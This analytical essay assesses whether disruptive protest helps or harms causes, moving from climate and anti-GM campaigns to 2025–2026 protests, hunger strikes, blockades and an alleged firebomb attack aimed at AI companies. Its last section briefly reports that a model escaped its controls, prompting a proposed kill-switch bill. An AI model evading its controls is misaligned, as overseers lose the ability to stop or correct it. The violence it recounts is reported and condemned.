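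According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, a 2025 review of research on radical flanks by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radical groups usually raise or lower support for moderate ones. Many studies found gains, but losses were more likely when the radicals were violent. In the experiment in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, even milder tactics reduced support for climate policies, and they did not increase support for the moderate group.

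Reviews limited to climate protest are more favourable. EHN's *Climate protests may shape politics more than you think* summarises a review of 50 studies, which found that climate protests shift opinion and news coverage without triggering backlash. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) describes a study in which protests made some previously unconcerned people concerned and did not reduce concern in any section of the population. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has a reason to highlight such studies. Climate campaigners also start with more public sympathy than most campaigners, so their results may not apply to less popular causes.

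### Whom the disruption hits, and when pollsters ask

Social Change Lab suspects that the target of a protest matters. When Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots in April 2022, the surveys found no sign that the protests reduced support for climate policy. In November, when the group stopped ordinary drivers, people who became more aware of it became very slightly less supportive of climate policy, though this could easily be chance.

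Two other protests may also have hurt their cause. In 2019 Extinction Rebellion disrupted a station in a largely working-class part of London at rush hour, and videos showed angry commuters dragging activists off a train. Even the founder of Social Change Lab thinks this probably harmed the cause. In Germany, members of the Last Generation glued themselves to roads. Hendrik Meyer, who studies media coverage of climate protest at the University of Hamburg, believes the results were "rather negative", possibly because Germans regard blocking cars as a moral offence in itself. German newspapers wrote about the group mainly in terms of extremism and crime, but usually reported the demands of the milder Fridays for Future. These are informed judgements rather than measurements, and Nylund's experiments found that readers were no kinder to activists who disrupted a fossil fuel company than to those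 who disrupted shoppers.

How much people sympathised with the cause beforehand may be more important. The Grand National protest did harm only among people who already had fairly unfavourable attitudes to animals. People with very favourable attitudes became more supportive, but there were too few of them to offset the loss. There were signs of the same pattern in the motorway surveys, where support for climate policy fell slightly among people who felt distant from Friends of the Earth and rose among its sympathisers. If this holds generally, the same protest could help a popular cause and harm an unpopular one.

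The results also depend on when researchers measure opinion. *Weather to protest* reports that the Black Lives Matter protests set off a conservative backlash at first but had moved voters in a progressive direction by the election. A survey soon after the protests began would have found only the backlash. One reader pointed out that the April 2022 surveys of Just Stop Oil could have missed a backlash that came later, because the last survey took place while some protests were still going on.

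Gains in attention are often just as brief. During Extinction Rebellion's ten-day occupation of central London in 2019, the share of people who named the environment among the top three issues facing Britain rose from about 18% to 28%, but a single event can push the issue out of the news again. The longest follow-up in this research comes from the Earth Day study. People in places with good weather that day were more supportive of environmental spending in surveys from 1977 to 1993. Birth defects were also less common there in the 1980s, which the researchers attribute to cleaner surroundings. That explanation is doubtful because only one of the five pollutants they examined clearly declined.

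### The campaign against genetically modified crops

Most of these protests concerned old disputes about race, tax or the environment. The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s is a closer parallel to AI, because the campaigners opposed a new technology that large companies were eager to sell and that had not yet caused an obvious disaster.

Companies began selling GM crops in the early 1990s, and few Europeans took much notice. The first large shipments reached Europe in 1996. Activists blocked ships, occupied the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto and destroyed crops in trial fields. They also lobbied supermarkets. The British chain Iceland abandoned GM ingredients in March 1998, and other major European chains had followed by spring 1999. Several countries banned crops that the European Union had approved, and in June 1999 five governments refused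 to approve any more. The EU then went several years without approving a new GM crop.

Opinion surveys from 1996 and 1999 show opposition to GM food rising from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Not all of that increase can be attributed to protests. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating infected beef, after assuring them for years that it was safe. The disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but the episode gave Europeans good reason to distrust officials who called a new food harmless. In 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, which also alarmed many people. There was no comparable group of countries without protests, so nobody can say how much opposition would have grown anyway.

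Still, the campaign shows that a movement can block ships and destroy property without losing public support, since any backlash was too weak to stop opposition to GM food from growing. The earlier cases suggest that the movement kept this support partly because activists damaged plants but hurt nobody, most people never met a blockade on their way to work, and many Europeans were uneasy about GM food before activists pulled up the first crops.

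Destroying the trial crops may even have reduced testing directly. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, partly because guarding a trial became expensive. But companies also had less reason to test crops they could not expect to sell.

AI campaigners start with a similar advantage in public opinion, as in many polls most people want AI regulated. Other conditions were easier for the opponents of GM food. The crops offered shoppers almost nothing, so a supermarket could drop them without annoying its customers, while many people use AI every day and would notice if it disappeared. The campaigners against GM food also had allies in government, because Green parties had joined ruling coalitions in several countries. Governments could keep the crops out of their own fields without much fear that a rival would gain a military or economic lead, but a government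 that stopped AI development would have to worry about a rival gaining such a lead.

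## Protests, blockades and attacks aimed at AI companies

People who protest outside AI companies have fewer allies than opponents of genetically modified crops had, and their largest crowds have numbered in the hundreds. Social Change Lab surveyed the public before and after Just Stop Oil protests, but nobody is known to have done the same for these AI protests. The evidence comes from news reports and from polls about AI that happened to be taken around the time of the protests.

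### Why PauseAI and Stop AI separated

PauseAI's code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law. Two people involved in the group, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, wanted to use nonviolent civil disobedience. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman, "I kicked them out" (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which demands a permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

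PauseAI lobbies legislators, who may be unwilling to meet people awaiting trial, while Stop AI uses arrests and trials to get attention. Stop AI supporters repeatedly blocked the front door of OpenAI's offices, and prosecutors charged some of them. In November 2025 an investigator for the defence walked on stage during a public talk by Sam Altman and served him with a subpoena to appear at the trial. UnHerd reported Stop AI's announcement that a jury of "normal people" would consider the threat of extinction for the first time in history. This overstated the jury's role, which in such a case is mainly to decide whether the defendants unlawfully blocked a door.

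Stop AI has since softened its message but kept its methods. Its supporters used to carry a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All". Matthew Hall, who became leader in autumn 2025, thought that people who get too scared shut down, and the group also began to talk about job losses, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Reichstadter had gone by then. UnHerd says he left that August amid internal disputes, while Stop AI says it removed him. He has continued to protest on his own and alongside other groups.

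### Lawful marches

The table lists the main demonstrations of 2026, including the two that ended in blockades.

| Date | Place | People | Main demand | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | About 300 at the peak | Slow down AI | None reported |
| March | San Francisco | Up to about 200 | Company heads commit to a pause | None reported |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Hundreds | End the race to build the most powerful AI | None reported |
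| 20 October | 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI | Freeze development until Congress sets rules | None reported |
| 19 November | San Francisco | More than 100 | Ban AI that improves itself | Four |
| 19 November | New York | No count reported | Freeze AI and refuse any bailout | At least four |

The London march was the biggest AI protest Britain had seen, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the whole day, including those who came only for the discussion afterwards. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen. The marchers walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google and briefly stopped traffic on a main road.

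At the march, PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, but illustrators in the crowd worried about their livelihoods, and many marchers brought up data centres and water. One guest speaker hardly mentioned AI and talked about the power of large companies. Anton Leicht would see this mix of concerns as the start of a takeover by people with other priorities, but it also drew ten times the usual crowd.

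The following month, a group called Stop the AI Race demonstrated outside Anthropic in San Francisco, then marched to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Futurism counted nearly 200 people, and the organiser, Michaël Trazzi, called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. The marchers wanted chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else did too. This condition addresses the usual objection that a company that pauses alone only lets a rival take the lead.

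Six months later, the heads of all three companies backed a coordinated slowdown, so the organisers could claim some credit. But the Hugging Face attack, the staff statement on pacing AI research and Jacob Coxon's resignation all happened in between, and any of these probably mattered more to the executives than a Saturday protest by 200 people.

*Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) includes photographs of a larger march between the three companies' offices in July. Irreplaceable organised the October rallies in 50 cities and campuses, two weeks before the midterm elections. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had founded the nonprofit only that August. Turnout was low in places, and KQED found about two dozen people outside OpenAI, some with signs about water and data centres.

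Opponents of data centres have achieved far more than protesters at AI companies. Data Center Watch, cited by Lichtenberg, counted at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. Residents can pressure the council that has to approve a data centre. People who march to Anthropic's headquarters can appeal only to the company's conscience or its concern for its reputation, because no official has to approve its next training run.

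### Hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop the race towards general AI immediately. A few days later Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reported that three men were taking part in the two cities.

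Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter. He wanted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if all other major companies agreed to do the same. He told Dazed that he had looked for something Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks". Trazzi later said that a close colleague had given Hassabis his letter.

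Neither company responded. Reichstadter ended his fast after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes, by which time the London strike had already finished. The strikers got press coverage, and Trazzi later organised the San Francisco march with a very similar demand.

A hunger strike works best when the target is responsible for keeping the striker alive, as a government is for a prisoner, or when a large audience will blame the target for a death. Anthropic was not holding Reichstadter in custody, and few people outside the AI world were following his strike. Some supporters of AI safety also objected to the method, arguing that it would mostly reach people who already agreed and would encourage others to hurt themselves for the same attention.

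Elliot Callender, 22, began his hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. His main demand is that the company stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists several of his other conditions. Anthropic could stop training AI altogether, or spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. It could also give all its products a notice titled "AI might kill everyone" that describes the Hugging Face attack.

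Meeting any one of Callender's eight conditions would end his fast, and the notice is the obvious one for Anthropic to consider. It would be easy to write, but it would tell some 250 million users that the technology they use might kill them, and it would show other campaigners that fasting works. Callender is relying on embarrassment to persuade the company. He told Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go more than 40 days, and he named OpenAI as his next target. A fast that long can kill, though he has said he will stop if his health falls below limits he has set.

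A second person joined him on the second day, and several more sat with him around a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. He was still fasting on 2 December, according to Pho. Anthropic did not immediately reply to Davis's request for comment.

### The blockade on Anthropic's first day of trading

Protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters after its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in the largest stock market debut ever. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported more than 100 protesters, while AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) reported around a hundred. Many of the protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

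By the afternoon most of the crowd had left, and a few people blocked the front doors to the lobby. Police arrested four of them, including Reichstadter, and then stood in a line in front of the doors. A police lieutenant said the four would get a ticket and a court date before being released (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*).

On the same day, police in New York arrested at least four people who had rushed to block the door of the Nasdaq building in Times Square. They belonged to a different coalition from the San Francisco protesters. Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*, quotes a group called Stop Funding Billionaires, which feared that pension funds would lose workers' savings when an AI bubble burst. Others objected to the use of AI for surveillance and war. A newspaper reader could easily have taken the two blockades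 for one movement, although the San Francisco protesters were afraid that AI companies would succeed rather than collapse.

The blockades delayed nothing important, since the shares traded as planned and Anthropic's researchers could presumably work from home. One strength of the San Francisco protest, unusual for confrontational advocacy, was that its target agreed with much of its premise. Anthropic had warned investors in its own paperwork that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Davis reports that prominent accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, had accused the company of being disingenuous about safety. Giving way to either set of critics would have caused Anthropic more trouble with the other.

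### Did the protests move Anthropic's staff?

Supporters of the 2025 fast chose Anthropic over companies they considered more reckless because many of its employees worry about AI themselves, so a hunger striker at the entrance might start arguments inside the company. They also thought Amodei, who has often spoken about the dangers, would look inconsistent if he ignored the striker.

There is very little evidence that the hunger strike worked. Callender says several Anthropic employees he talked to were sympathetic, according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Their sympathy may have been sincere, but most people would be kind to a hunger striker whatever they thought of his demands. No employee is known to have said that a protest changed their mind.

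Coxon lent the November demonstration the authority of a former insider by joining it, but protests don't appear to have prompted his resignation from Anthropic. He started there long after Reichstadter's fast, and although the July march reached the company's offices while he worked there, he gave other reasons for resigning. The Hugging Face attack also explains the July staff statement better than the protests do.

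The hope may be misplaced. The researchers interviewed at frontier companies already discussed the dangers with one another, so Anthropic's staff could learn little from a chalkboard. A protest can still make them uncomfortable, but someone who took the job because Anthropic seemed the safest company can easily conclude that the protesters are targeting the wrong one.

### The threat of November 2025

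Kirchner, the other founder of Stop AI, apparently disliked the group's softer message. In November 2025 he stormed out of a planning meeting, and later came back and asked for access to the group's money. Hall says that when the group refused, Kirchner hit him in the head several times and told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner apologised, but Stop AI expelled him, and he disappeared.

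A member of Stop AI then warned the police that Kirchner might be a danger to people at AI companies. According to Goldman, callers told the police he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people, and OpenAI told employees to shelter in place. Members of Stop AI say they knew of no specific threat. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing the following April. His friends said he was overwhelmed by fear that AI would harm his sister.

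### The attack of April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026 somebody threw a firebomb at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Fortune (2026), a federal complaint alleges that he intended to kill Altman and carried a document naming other AI executives. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty.

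Two days later, police arrested two people over a shooting near the house. It is unclear whether they were targeting Altman, and Transformer says they reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But he had used both groups' public forums. PauseAI found that he had posted 34 messages over two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI said that he joined its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

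### Does talk of extinction make people violent?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blames apocalyptic rhetoric. She told Goldman that it can radicalise young and anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. She accepts that Elmore has never called for it. Tech Policy Press published a similar argument, citing Theodore Kaczynski, the American who spent nearly 20 years bombing people connected with technology and also justified his attacks as a way to prevent a disaster for humanity.

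Some campaigners share part of this worry. After Kirchner vanished, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, asked others to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after clips circulated of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

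Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people too easily confuse groups that want to destroy technology with groups that want to regulate or pause it. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause, and that authorities can make violence more likely by dismissing these groups' concerns. He gave the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machines.

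Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Elmore said that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages. Transformer adds that climate activists have warned of catastrophe for decades without much violence against oil executives.

The language did not begin with campaigners. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* pointed out that in 2015 Altman himself had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". After the attack, he wrote that fear of AI was justified but asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", as quoted in eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*.

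Weiss-Blatt and Lubrano could both be right. Warnings of extinction have reached many millions of people and almost none have attacked anyone, so the effect on a typical listener must be tiny. In an audience that large, a tiny effect could still produce an occasional attacker. Violence can also have other motives. In Indiana that spring, somebody shot at the home of a councilman who had supported a data centre and left a sign against data centres on the doorstep.

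This also doesn't mean campaigners should stop warning people. If the danger is real, as the companies' own executives say it is, the public needs to know about it. Campaigners have more choice about what they say alongside the warning. Confidently telling an anxious 20-year-old that the world will end by a certain date and that nothing can be done seems far more dangerous than giving the same warning with a march to attend or a senator to write to, though no study has tested this for AI.

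### Public support for regulation after April 2026

Polls show no sign that the attack turned many people against AI regulation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in surveys from March 2025 and April 2026, most American voters preferred stricter rules even if they made the country somewhat less competitive. In the April 2026 survey, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. A later Fox News poll found that voters saw AI regulation as urgent and put safeguards ahead of innovation.

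These are weak tests. The two Change Research surveys are 13 months apart, so support could have risen for a year and then dipped after the attack without the surveys showing it. Another Fox News poll, from 17 to 20 April 2026, was much better timed, but its question about which party would handle AI better doesn't measure support for regulation. Even two identical, well-timed polls could have missed a small change.

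A backlash is even harder to detect when comparing polls from different firms. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from September 2024 in which 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, and another firm's poll from April 2025 in which 64% of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI. If an attack had happened between the two polls, somebody would surely have called the eight-point difference a backlash, but it probably comes from how the questions were worded and who was asked.

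Opinion was also moving before April. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a Quinnipiac poll, released eleven days before the attack, in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. Lichtenberg cites three organisations that date the turn against data centres to February and March. The Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and an election campaign full of arguments about jobs and electricity bills came afterwards. With so much else happening that year, nobody can isolate the effect of one firebomb, or of several small marches, in national polls.

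The polls make a large and lasting collapse in support unlikely. That is mildly reassuring about a failed attack by one man whom both groups disowned, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if somebody killed an executive, or if a known campaign group were responsible. In the civil rights studies, violent protest moved voters towards the protesters' opponents.

### The groups' reputation and access

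No known poll covers Americans' views of PauseAI or Stop AI, so any harm to their reputations is hard to measure. Sizemore told Goldman that some members were anxious about being associated with the attack. Reporters began asking Elmore about the attack while she was on her way to a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. She said they were "smearing" PauseAI by linking it to the suspect. The July march in San Francisco still drew hundreds of people, at least as many as the one in March.

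Many people on social media, by contrast, celebrated the attacker. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, quotes one who wanted him freed because, in their view, he had done nothing wrong. People who post such comments are not a fair sample of the public, but opponents could still use the comments against campaigners who had condemned the attack.

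Companies tightened their security. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal report (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby five days after the attack and told a guard that somebody would kill one of its executives. He left without violence. Police records show several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. A judge had already barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises after earlier protests, and in December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly breaking that order.

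Guards and locked doors make protest harder without changing what a company builds. Ellis and colleagues report that executives are also reconsidering how they talk about their products. If executives stopped mentioning extinction, groups such as ControlAI would lose one of their best arguments, because these groups open their briefings with a warning that the chief executives signed. Anthropic, at least, hasn't stopped, as its paperwork for investors showed that autumn.

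OpenAI's policy did not harden either. A week after the attack, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, criticised "doomers" and said that irresponsible talk about AI has consequences. But by September, Lehane (2026) had promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to work with Congress on mandatory national safety rules. That summer's staff pressure and safety incidents are likelier reasons for the promise than the attack at Altman's gate, but a company set on punishing the safety movement would be unlikely to have made it.

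### Opponents and legislators

Opponents of the safety movement quickly used the attack against it. A White House AI adviser said that doomers "need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) said that "AI doomers" had begun attacking technology companies, although only one man had been accused. The blogger thezvi, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, had condemned the attack as immoral in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* and warned that nothing would hurt the cause more.

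This is the guilt by association that Leicht had predicted. Any resulting loss to the cause is harder to find. The administration was already hostile before the attack. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already complained of a "doomer industrial complex". Leading the Future had started raising money eight months before the attack, and Illinois still enacted its compulsory audits three months after it.

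Legislators became more worried about AI during 2026, citing incidents and warnings from insiders. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" after OpenAI disclosed that a model had escaped its controls, according to Lieu's office. The bill would let officials order a company to shut down a model that endangered lives or the economy. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's resignation. None of the three is known to have credited a march, fast or blockade.
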